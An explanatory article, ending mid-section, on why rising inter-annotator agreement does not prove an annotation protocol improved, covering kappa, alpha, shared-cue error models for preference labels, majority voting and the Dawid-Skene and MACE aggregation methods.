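# Inter-annotator agreement as evidence that an annotation protocol has improved

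## What agreement measures and why teams rely on it

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same items independently give them the same labels. Researchers compute it because most labeling tasks have no known correct answers. For example, nobody knows in advance whether a given sentence is sarcastic, so the easiest way to check one person's label is to compare it with a second person's. Computing researchers adopted the measure from the social sciences, and it is now the most common sign of quality for human-labeled data, including the data that developers collect to train language models. Teams also use it to judge changes in how they collect labels. If annotators agree more after a team rewrites the instructions or redesigns the labeling screen, the team concludes that the labels have improved.

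That conclusion matters a good deal for preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judges better. Suppose the prompt asks how many days February had in 1900. The first response has three paragraphs, with a heading and a bulleted list. It confidently explains that every fourth year is a leap year and gives the answer as 29. The second response is a single line that correctly gives the answer as 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. An annotator who looks up the rule will choose the second response, but one who is on the fortieth comparison of the afternoon may well choose the first because it looks more careful.

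The choice then goes into the training of a reward model, a model that learns from many such choices to give any response a score. The usual method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

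so that only the difference between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators made are as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. If the annotator chose the long wrong answer about 1900, its score goes up relative to the right one. If thousands of choices lean the same way, the reward model can fit them by scoring length and layout. The developer then trains a language model to produce responses that score highly, and the language model learns to write long answers with bullet points.

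Superficial cues such as length, formatting and a confident tone are easy to see but only loosely tied to quality. Annotators have some reason to use them, since longer answers are often more complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data, and there is experimental evidence for confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers with experts and found that the crowdworkers trusted assertive responses more and caught fewer of the factual errors in them.

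An annotation protocol is everything that determines how labels are produced: the question, the instructions, the interface, the tools, the choice and training of annotators, and the rule for combining several labels into one. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public preference dataset, had instructions to rate correct answers above incorrect ones, to search the internet when unsure, and to prefer the better formatted response when the user asked for no particular format. The last instruction shows that a protocol can itself make a cue, in this case formatting, count toward the label.

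To reduce reliance on superficial cues, a protocol might strip formatting from the responses before annotators see them, or require annotators to check one factual claim before they choose. Such a change is meant to affect pairs like the one about 1900, where the cue favors one response and correctness favors the other. When the longer answer is also the better one, a successful change leaves the label unchanged. Success therefore depends on which response annotators choose when the cue and correctness conflict, which is different from how often they agree.

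### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, it is the share of matching pairs of labels, averaged over the items. In 2008 Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrated the calculation with 100 utterances that two coders sort into statements and requests for information:

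| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders match on 20 + 50 items, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of those matches happen by chance, since two people who label at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. A team that adds an "about the same" button to a two-way choice can therefore expect raw agreement to drop even if its annotators judge as well as before.

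Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each coder uses each label. Coder A chose "statement" for 30% of the items and coder B for 40%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items. For "request" the figure is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, so the coders achieved roughly a third of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

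Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha pools the labels of all annotators to estimate how often they would disagree by chance. The table above holds 200 labels, 70 of them "statement" and 130 "request", and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 0.457. The coders actually differed on 30% of the items, which makes alpha about 0.34, nearly the same as kappa. Alpha is useful because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also treat some disagreements as larger than others, so that "much better" against "slightly better" counts for less than "much better" against "much worse". A weighted version of kappa can also do this for two annotators.

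Chance correction matters most when one label is far more common than the other. Take 100 responses and two annotators who mark whether each contains an error, and let each annotator flag five. Expected agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 before anyone has read a word. Two possible outcomes:

| | Both pass | Only one flags | Both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag in common | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
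| Two flags in common | 92 | 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

In the first row the annotators agree on 90% of the responses but never flag the same response as having an error. Some writers call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend it because, with labels this skewed, kappa comes close to the share of one annotator's flags that the other annotator also raised (two of five in the second row), and only the rare label shows whether annotators can tell the items apart. But kappa also depends on the mix of items as well as the annotators' skill, so when a team compares two protocols on different batches, a difference in kappa may come from the batches.

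The correction for chance also accounts only for the agreement expected if annotators chose independently, each in proportion to how often they use each label. It does not correct for agreement that arises because both annotators follow the same cue. For example, if two annotators always pick the longer response, and its position on the screen is randomized, their kappa is 1.

### The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.8

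Teams usually compare a coefficient with one of two thresholds, 0.67 or 0.8. Both come from content analysis, a social science method in which human coders sort texts such as newspaper articles into categories. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta urged computational linguists to adopt kappa and repeated a convention from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that values above 0.8 indicate good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Carletta also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used. Teams adopted the thresholds more readily than the caveat. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff had offered the lower threshold very cautiously, and that by 2004 he considered even 0.8 a rather low standard.

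Medical researchers use a different scale, from Landis and Koch (1977), on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial". A kappa of 0.65 is therefore substantial in one field but too low for even a tentative conclusion in another. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) calls such boundaries arbitrary and finds no theoretical foundation for them.

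The 0.67 and 0.8 thresholds come from content analysis, where the coded texts are the finding and the coefficient indicates whether other coders, with the same written instructions, would reproduce it. Carletta held that subjective coding of this kind has no real experts, and that what counts is how well untrained coders manage with the instructions alone. Nothing in this history ties either threshold to a rate of correct labels.

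Krippendorff's rules also require coders to work independently, from instructions fixed in advance, and a coefficient computed in another way measures something else. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 preference comparisons, well above either threshold. They collected three to five labels for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most with one another, and dropped the comparisons in which even those three differed widely. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high figure. The 0.890 therefore describes the finished dataset, and two new annotators with the same instructions would very probably agree less.

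### From reliability to validity

Reliability is whether repeating the labeling gives the same labels, and validity is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Agreement between annotators is one form of reliability. Another is test-retest reliability, which is whether the same annotator gives the same label on a later day. Researchers seldom check test-retest reliability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of 56 papers that report it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

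Annotators can be inconsistent even with their own earlier preference labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. Still, people who often reverse their own choices can agree with others only to a limited extent.

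Low reliability limits validity. Suppose that each pair has one correct choice, as the pair about 1900 does. Whenever two annotators choose differently, one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 30% of the pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. High agreement, however, doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators who agree on every pair may be right on all of them or on none. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about witnesses, who may share a prejudice and so agree on something false.

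When a team concludes that labels improved because agreement rose after a protocol change, it draws a conclusion about validity from evidence about reliability. This assumes that the annotators converged on the right response, which is often a fair assumption. If half the annotators had read "better" as "more polite" and the new instructions say "more accurate", a rise in agreement probably reflects real improvement. But annotators can also converge because the new instructions single out something easy to see. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) identifies oversimplified or biased guidelines as one source of high agreement and warns that tight deadlines may be another because they encourage superficial judgments. In such cases, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Nor does a fall in agreement by itself show that the change failed, because annotators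 who stop counting bullet points and start checking facts may differ in how well they check.

Agreement measured on a sample can also rise by chance. The agreement values that Klie and colleagues found for partly double-labeled datasets were based on a median of 200 items. If raw agreement is 70% on 200 items under the old protocol and 76% on another 200 under the new one, sampling error alone could produce the difference.

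Preference labels add a complication because some pairs have no correct choice, as when one user wants the detailed answer and another finds it too wordy. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement may mean little for preference tasks for this reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that many annotators have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from the context, so someone has to establish that the labels are preferences before anyone combines them. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model against a reward model. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Selecting for consistency can therefore change what a model learns from a dataset, though the reversals alone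 do not show whether the new verdicts are better. The inference from agreement is easiest to test on items that have a correct answer, such as the February 1900 example.

### How common the practice is

The best count of what teams do comes from Klie and colleagues, who went through 591 papers that introduced text datasets, using a list of datasets as it stood in November 2022. Of these, 314 reported human annotation or validation. In 16 of the 314, people only validated data that a program had produced, which leaves 298 papers with human annotators in the full sense. Those 298 estimated the quality of their data as follows, some of them in more than one way:

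| Method | Papers | Share of 298 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 156 | 52% |
| Error rate, from inspecting finished labels | 54 | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 28 | 9% |
| None stated | 102 | 34% |

Papers reported agreement nearly three times as often as an error rate, although only the error rate and the control questions compare labels with an answer someone believes is correct. About half of the papers that reported agreement gave the number without interpretation, and a few described values below 0.3 as reasonable. One person did all the coding for the survey, which covers only what the papers mentioned. The survey also leans toward popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues expect ordinary practice to be worse.

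These counts cover papers that report agreement, and they do not show how many teams used it to choose between two protocols. The standard advice, however, includes that use. Klie and colleagues, following earlier handbooks, recommend a loop in which the team annotates a batch, estimates its quality, revises the guidelines or retrains the annotators if the quality is too low, and repeats. Agreement is one of the recommended ways to estimate quality, and it is the one that teams report most. Of the 298 papers, 68 described a loop of this kind. A team that uses agreement alone to decide when to stop is inferring that higher agreement means a better protocol, even if it never states this.

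Harvey and colleagues report some of the reasons teams rely on agreement. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and, in late 2025, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine of whom had also managed them. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement, and four had compared labels with gold labels, the answers that experts fix beforehand. Most of the managers tried to reach high agreement. Four interviewees said explicitly that high agreement need not mean correct labels, but interviewees still pursued it, partly because they felt that outsiders would not accept the data without it. One described a gap between "what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Agreement is also convenient, because a team can compute it for any labeling task once two people have labeled the same items. If the team already had correct answers for every item,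 it would not need the annotation. The interviews covered only ten researchers, all in North America, so they do not show how widespread these attitudes are.

In one of the interviews, a researcher described coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualized a woman. Speakers interrupted one another constantly, and the coders could not settle whether an exchange counted once or three times. The team changed the protocol to annotate whole exchanges instead of sentences because it expected agreement to rise. Three references to a woman's sexual wishes now counted as one, although the researcher knew that repetition affects listeners. The new labels were easier to agree on but recorded less of the stereotyping the study was about.

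Two position papers from education research argue against using agreement to decide whether labeled data is acceptable. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that high agreement can hide shallow labels, and that a field which equates consensus with correctness will train its models to reproduce human flaws. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, object to requiring a kappa above 0.8 before a dataset can be used. Their example is a scheme that defines student engagement as raising one's hand. Annotators will agree almost perfectly, but they will label every quiet student who is following the lesson as disengaged. They also criticize papers in which annotators discussed their disagreements until kappa reached 0.80, because the discussion may simply have forced a consensus.

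Both papers argue a position and report no new experiment on whether agreement misleads. They are also not independent of each other, and one author of the second, René Kizilcec, co-wrote the interview study. *Beyond Agreement* describes a case where the usual inference would have been correct. When raters of students' short answers compared two answers at a time instead of assigning each one to a category, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and accuracy rose by 13%. The researchers knew accuracy had improved because they had measured it separately.

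## How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

When Thomas and colleagues had raters compare students' answers two at a time, agreement and accuracy rose together. Most teams expect this as a matter of course, and a simple model of two annotators supports them up to a point. Suppose that every pair of responses has one correct choice, that each annotator makes it with probability p, and that neither annotator's mistakes have anything to do with the other's. On a two-way choice the annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

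agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Annotators who are right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of the pairs, and annotators who are right 90% of the time agree on 82%. As long as p is above 0.5, higher agreement means higher accuracy, and a team can even work out the accuracy from the agreement:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Under this model, a rise in agreement from 70% to 76% means that accuracy rose from about 82% to 86%, and the team can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers.

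The model assumes that annotators do better than chance, which is usually safe, although annotators who are right only 25% of the time would also agree on 62.5% of the pairs. The inference depends mostly on independence, meaning that one annotator's mistake on a pair makes the other's no more likely. Hard pairs violate this assumption because annotators tend to get the same ones wrong. Difficulty alone at worst leaves annotators guessing, whereas a misleading cue can lead most of them to the wrong response. James opens the 2026 guide to agreement statistics by writing that the consistency of human judgments determines the validity of datasets, but this holds only if consistent annotators have no common source of error.

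### Adding a shared cue

Suppose now that annotators sometimes go by length. On each pair, an annotator picks the longer response with probability s, and otherwise judges privately and is right with probability p. The longer response is the correct one in a share c of the pairs. The accuracy of a single annotator is then

accuracy = sc + (1 − s)p

To find the agreement, split the pairs into two groups. Where the longer response is correct, an annotator gets the pair right by following the cue or by judging well, with probability a = s + (1 − s)p. Where it is wrong, only private judgment can give the right answer, with probability b = (1 − s)p. Within each group the annotators are independent, so the earlier formula applies to each group, weighted by its size:

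agreement = c[a² + (1 − a)²] + (1 − c)[b² + (1 − b)²]

Let p be 0.75 and c be 0.6, so length is a slightly better guide than a coin toss but a worse one than the annotators' own judgment. The table shows what happens as annotators rely more on length. The kappa values are for annotators who choose the left and right responses equally often, which makes expected agreement 0.5.

| Reliance on the cue (s) | Accuracy of one annotator | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of a five-person majority vote |
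|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 72.0% | 61.6% | 0.23 | 83.8% |
| 0.4 | 69.0% | 64.9% | 0.30 | 74.7% |
| 0.6 | 66.0% | 72.4% | 0.45 | 66.0% |
| 0.8 | 63.0% | 84.1% | 0.68 | 61.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 60.0% |

When s rises from 0.2 to 0.8, agreement rises from 61.6% to 84.1% and kappa from 0.23 to 0.68, just above the lower of the two usual thresholds, but accuracy falls from 72% to 63%. A team that used the independent model would conclude from the same agreement figures that accuracy had risen from 74% to 91%.

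The reason is easier to see with the agreement formula in another form. Writing m for the accuracy of one annotator, it simplifies to

agreement = m² + (1 − m)² + 2c(1 − c)s²

The terms with m give the agreement of two independent annotators with that accuracy, and the last term gives the extra agreement that comes from following the same cue. As s rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first part falls from 59.7 to 53.4 percentage points because accuracy falls, but the second rises from 1.9 to 30.7, so total agreement increases. The extra term is largest when c is 0.5, so a cue unrelated to correctness adds the most agreement.

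Now read the table from the bottom up. A team finds that its annotators lean on length, and it changes the protocol so that s falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Each annotator becomes 9 points more accurate and the five-person vote almost 23 points more accurate, but kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.23. If the team judges the change by agreement, it will go back to the old protocol. It would probably do so even if the change also made annotators better at judging for themselves. Suppose that p rises from 0.75 to 0.90 along with the fall in s. Accuracy goes from 63% to 84%, and agreement still falls, from 84% to 75%. Private accuracy would have to reach nearly 98% before agreement got back to where it was. (At very low reliance on the cue the effect reverses slightly: freeing annotators from it altogether, from s = 0.2 to 0, raises agreement by about a point.)

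Following a cue lowers accuracy only if c is below p, that is, if the cue is less accurate than the annotator's own judgment. Tired or untrained annotators might do better by following a good cue, and then agreement and accuracy would rise together. But even when each annotator becomes more accurate, the final labels can get worse if they come from a vote. With c at 0.8 and p still at 0.75, moving s from 0 to 0.8 raises each annotator's accuracy from 75% to 79% but cuts the accuracy of the five-person vote from 89.6% to 80.4%. This happens because a vote can correct mistakes that only a few annotators make, but a wrong cue leads many of them to make the same mistake.

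### What happens to majority votes

Voting theorists have used this model for decades. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certainly right as the group grows. Boland, Proschan and Tong, in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (1989), relaxed the independence assumption by adding an opinion leader whom each voter follows with a fixed probability, and who affects votes exactly as the shared cue does.

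*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to voters of unequal ability and gives a threshold for the leader's influence. Large groups find the right answer if the probability of following the leader is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which the average voter's private judgment favors the right option over any wrong one. With p = 0.75 on a two-way choice, Δ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the threshold is one third. Below the threshold, most annotators are right even on pairs where the cue is wrong, so a larger panel gives better labels. Above it, most annotators are wrong on those pairs, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. At s = 0.8, a vote of five is less accurate than a single annotator (61% against 63%), and with more annotators its accuracy approaches 60%, the accuracy of the cue itself.

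The practical question is how strongly annotators' errors go together. This is hard to measure in people because it requires correct answers and many labels per item. There are good measurements for language models that judge text, which developers increasingly use in place of annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges:

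effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty explain little of the excess. In the shared-cue example, raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the error correlation between two annotators from 0.05 to 0.66, so five annotators are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones before the change and 1.4 after it.

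Kohli also estimated that ten human labels on the same kinds of items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which suggests that people share fewer errors than models do. But the estimate is weak evidence about cues, because the correct label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people, so an error most people make counted as the right answer.

Accurate judges can share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared five small open-weight models with three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on preference pairs with trusted labels. The small models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. The leading models were right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The leading models are still preferable, but their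 agreement adds less evidence than it appears to. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of the judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable, so lower correlation does not prove that a panel has improved.

### The ceiling that disagreement puts on accuracy

None of this makes agreement useless, because disagreement is proof of error. Since one of two annotators who differ on a pair must be wrong, the disagreement rate sets an upper limit on average accuracy:

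average accuracy ≤ 1 − (disagreement rate / 2)

The limit doesn't assume independence, and it also holds for tasks with more than two labels, because at least one of two disagreeing annotators must still be wrong. A team that needs individual labels to be 90% accurate can therefore reject any protocol under which annotators disagree on more than 20% of the pairs. If the team has separately measured accuracy under the old protocol, the limit can also show that a protocol change failed. Suppose annotators were 85% accurate under the old protocol and agree on only 64% of comparable pairs under the new one. Their accuracy is now at most 82%, so it must have fallen, leaving aside sampling error.

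Accuracy can fall even as its ceiling rises. In the shared-cue example, the ceiling rises from 80.8% to 92.1% while accuracy falls from 72% to 63%. The agreement rate also sets a floor. In the worst case, the annotators are wrong on every pair on which they agree, and on a two-way choice their average accuracy is then half the disagreement rate. At 61.6% agreement, accuracy can be anywhere from 19.2% to 80.8%, and at 84.1% it can be anywhere from 8.0% to 92.1%. Higher agreement alone therefore widens the range of possible accuracy in both directions. Teams usually have good reason to dismiss the bottom of the range, but that reason comes from what they know about the annotators and the task rather than from the agreement rate.

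The ceiling also applies only to individual labels. At s = 0.2, the five-person vote is right 83.8% of the time, above the 80.8% ceiling for individual labels. The final labels can therefore be good even when agreement between annotators is low, if each item gets several labels and the errors are mostly independent.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Carletta urged computational linguists to adopt kappa in 1996, but in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), she and Reidsma warned against relying on its thresholds. Their starting point is that labels now serve mainly to train and test models, and that a model learns any pattern in its training labels, including patterns in the mistakes. Whether a given amount of disagreement matters should then depend on whether the mistakes have a pattern.

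They tested this by simulation, so they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and one feature that could take five values, and varied the strength of the relationship between feature and label in eight steps. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, in 200 versions with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and scored its predictions on the other 1,000 items twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real team would have to, and once against the true ones.

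When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network performed well even at very low kappa, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, since some correct predictions were compared with corrupted labels and counted as errors. When the annotator instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same fault, so these errors could count as correct. Below a certain kappa, measured performance was higher than real performance. This threshold was about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong. It was within the range that researchers usually tolerate when the relationship was moderate or strong, and could be above 0.8 when it was weak.

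In this simulation, kappa still fell as the annotator made more mistakes, so the result is narrower than the shared-cue example. It shows that labels with harmless mistakes and labels with misleading ones can have the same kappa. If a preference dataset followed the shared-cue model with s = 0.8, a reward model that had learned only to prefer the longer response would match 91% of the annotators' labels on new pairs but be right on only 60% of them. A perfect reward model would match 63% of the labels. The same problem affects tests of whether a language model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes such a test, points out that any test with human labels as its reference has this limitation, because a model that repeats the humans' errors agrees with them.

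To check for patterned errors, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label is associated with the other's. If the mistakes are random, there should be no association. If one annotator keeps labeling rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other gets them right, that pair of labels will recur among the disagreements, and the test will show it. They add that the test can miss patterns, for instance because too few items were labeled by both annotators.

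Errors that all annotators share are a more basic problem for the check, because they never appear among the disagreements. In the shared-cue example, 69% of wrong labels are on disputed pairs at s = 0.2, but only 21% are at s = 0.8. A team that reviews only its disagreements would miss the other 79%. The check also cannot work in its original form when annotators simply choose between two responses. If two annotators disagree, one must have chosen the left response and the other the right, so their labels on disputed pairs are always perfectly associated. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's accuracy from the labels have a related problem, because they usually assume independent errors.

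### Errors among the items on which annotators agree

A common response to doubtful labels is to keep only the items on which annotators agree. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) calculates how clean such a subset is. Its model has easy items, on which all annotators give the same, trustworthy label, and hard items, which each annotator labels by flipping a coin. Annotators sometimes agree on hard items by chance, so the subset includes some of them.

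Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often, and agree on 900. Kappa is 0.8, which meets the higher threshold. But annotators who guess at random agree as often as they disagree, so the 100 disagreements suggest that they also agreed by luck on about 100 items, or 11% of the agreed items. To be 95% sure of not underestimating this share, the team should allow for 13.8%. The labels on these items are noise, although if the items have correct answers, about half of the labels will be right by luck. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of the agreed items are noise, the team could accept at most 33 disagreements in the 1,000 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

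More annotators help a great deal, because five coins all land the same way only once in 16 throws. In another of their examples, five people label 1,000 items and are unanimous on 660. Kappa is about 0.64, below both thresholds, but no more than 5% of the unanimous items are noise, again with 95% confidence. A team that followed the thresholds would keep all the data in the two-annotator project and throw out the better subset in the five-annotator one.

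The authors had seen people withdraw some of their own metaphor labels when they reviewed them four to eight weeks later, and considered coin-flipping a reasonable first model of such doubt. They acknowledge that real annotators also make mistakes on easy items and that there may be several degrees of difficulty. The model's main limitation for judging a protocol is that it assumes each annotator's coin flips are independent of the others'. At s = 0.8 in the shared-cue example, five annotators are unanimous on 64% of the pairs with a kappa of 0.68, close to the figures in the five-annotator project. But 28% of the unanimous labels are wrong, because the annotators followed the same cue. Kohli's test of nine language models found a similar problem on real items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from equally accurate but independent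 judges would have been correct 99.99% of the time.

### The attenuation paradox

Psychologists who design tests met a version of this problem in the 1940s. Reliability is how consistently a test ranks people, and validity is how well the scores match the ability it should measure. Under classical test theory, designers should make the questions correlate more strongly with one another, since this makes the total score more reliable. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, recounts how Ledyard Tucker considered the extreme case in 1946. If every question were perfectly reliable and equally difficult, anyone who passed one would pass them all. The only possible scores would be zero and full marks, so a long test would give the examiner no more information than a single question. Jane Loevinger named this effect the attenuation paradox in 1954 and called reliability paradoxical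 because raising it can lower validity.

Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, reproduced the effect in a simulation. He gave a test of 40 right-or-wrong questions to 1,000 simulated groups of 114 people, with a wider spread of ability in some groups than in others. Across most of the range, groups with higher reliability also had higher validity, as the textbook formula predicts. But at the highest reliabilities validity fell, because people of very different ability all scored close to zero or full marks, so their scores were stable but no longer reflected the differences between them.

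The loss here comes from redundancy, not from a superficial cue, since every question measures the right ability. Something similar can happen to preference labels if a team uses the vote split to estimate how much better one response is. With five annotators who weigh things a little differently, a slightly better response might win 3–2 and a far better one 5–0. If new instructions make all five apply the same rule, every vote is 5–0, and the labels no longer separate a narrow win from a clear one, even if the rule always picks the better response.

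Researchers disagreed from the start about how often the paradox matters in practice. Lord (1954) replied to Loevinger in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong measure of validity here. With a better measure, the paradox still occurs but over a smaller range, and Lord thought that people greatly exaggerated how often real tests fall within it. Engelhard reports in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Tucker was amazed at how low item reliabilities had to be to give the best measurement, but still advised that it was safer for them to be too high. Individual preference labels are usually far from perfectly reliable, so a team whose agreement has risen from 62% to 84% has more reason to suspect a shared cue than this paradox.

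## Whether shared errors can be found or discouraged from the labels alone

A team that suspects its annotators rely on a shared cue would like to confirm it without paying experts to determine the correct answers. Statistical methods can estimate each annotator's accuracy from the labels alone, and economists have designed payment schemes to keep annotators careful when nobody checks their work. Both can work well, but only under conditions that a shared cue violates.

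### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene proposed the standard statistical method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method treats each item's true label as unknown and describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the annotator is to choose each label for each possible true label. For example, a matrix might show that an annotator favors the left response, picking it in 90% of the pairs where it is better and in 30% of those where it is worse.

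If the team knew the true labels, it could fill in the matrices by counting, and if it knew the matrices, it could work out the most probable labels. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe the usual solution, which alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's matrix from them.
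3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each true label is for each item. The probability of label k is proportional to the share of items with that label, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if k is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

Suppose two annotators with an estimated accuracy of 90% choose the left-hand response and one with an estimated accuracy of 60% chooses the right-hand response. If both answers are equally common, the odds that the left-hand response is correct are (0.9/0.1)² × (0.4/0.6), or 54 to 1.

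Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label. When that is roughly true, the method can do much better than a majority vote. Ibrahim and colleagues report a comparison in which it cut the share of wrong labels from 21.3% to 12.0% on one crowdsourced dataset and from 34.9% to 30.0% on another. But *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels" because its only evidence about accuracy is how well annotators match their peers.

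An example with five annotators and ten pairs of responses shows the effect of a shared cue. The longer response (L) is correct in pairs 1 to 6, and the shorter one (S) is correct in pairs 7 to 10. Annotators A to D pick the longer response, except for one slip each, while E checks the facts and is always right. Because the left-right order is random, a simple version of the model with one accuracy per annotator is enough.

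| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | True accuracy | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | S | S | | |
| A | L | S | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | 50% | 90% |
| B | L | L | L | S | L | L | L | L | L | L | 50% | 90% |
| C | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | L | L | 70% | 90% |
| D | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | L | 70% | 90% |
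| E | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | S | S | 100% | 60% |

The majority vote is L on every pair, so E starts with four apparent mistakes and A to D with one each. Step 3 then gives E's vote less weight, and the estimates barely move. The model ends up wrong on pairs 7 to 10 and gives each wrong label a probability of about 98% or more. Starting from a better guess would not help, because under the independence assumption these fifty labels are several hundred times as probable if A to D are accurate as they are if E is. More pairs with the same pattern would only raise the probabilities of the wrong labels. Four careful annotators and one careless one could have produced the same labels, and the model's estimates would then be right.

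The same problem can occur with real data. Kohli gave sets of sentence pairs to nine language models whose errors were highly correlated. On one of these sets, the Dawid-Skene labels were right 70.7% of the time, while a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time.

### MACE and models of correlated annotators

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes a widely used relative of the model, designed to catch people who click through tasks for the money. MACE assumes that an annotator either tries, and gives the true label, or spams. Spammers choose labels by personal habit, such as always picking the first option, regardless of the item. On three datasets with expert answers, trust scores from the better version of MACE correlated with annotators' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for their raw agreement with others. Hovy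 and colleagues also warn against raising agreement by removing the annotators who agree least, because this always improves the figure, however good those annotators were, until only one is left.

MACE can detect someone who always picks the left response or who picks at random. It can't represent someone who always picks the longer response, because that person's label changes from item to item and matches other annotators' labels. In the example above, E would look like the part-time spammer.

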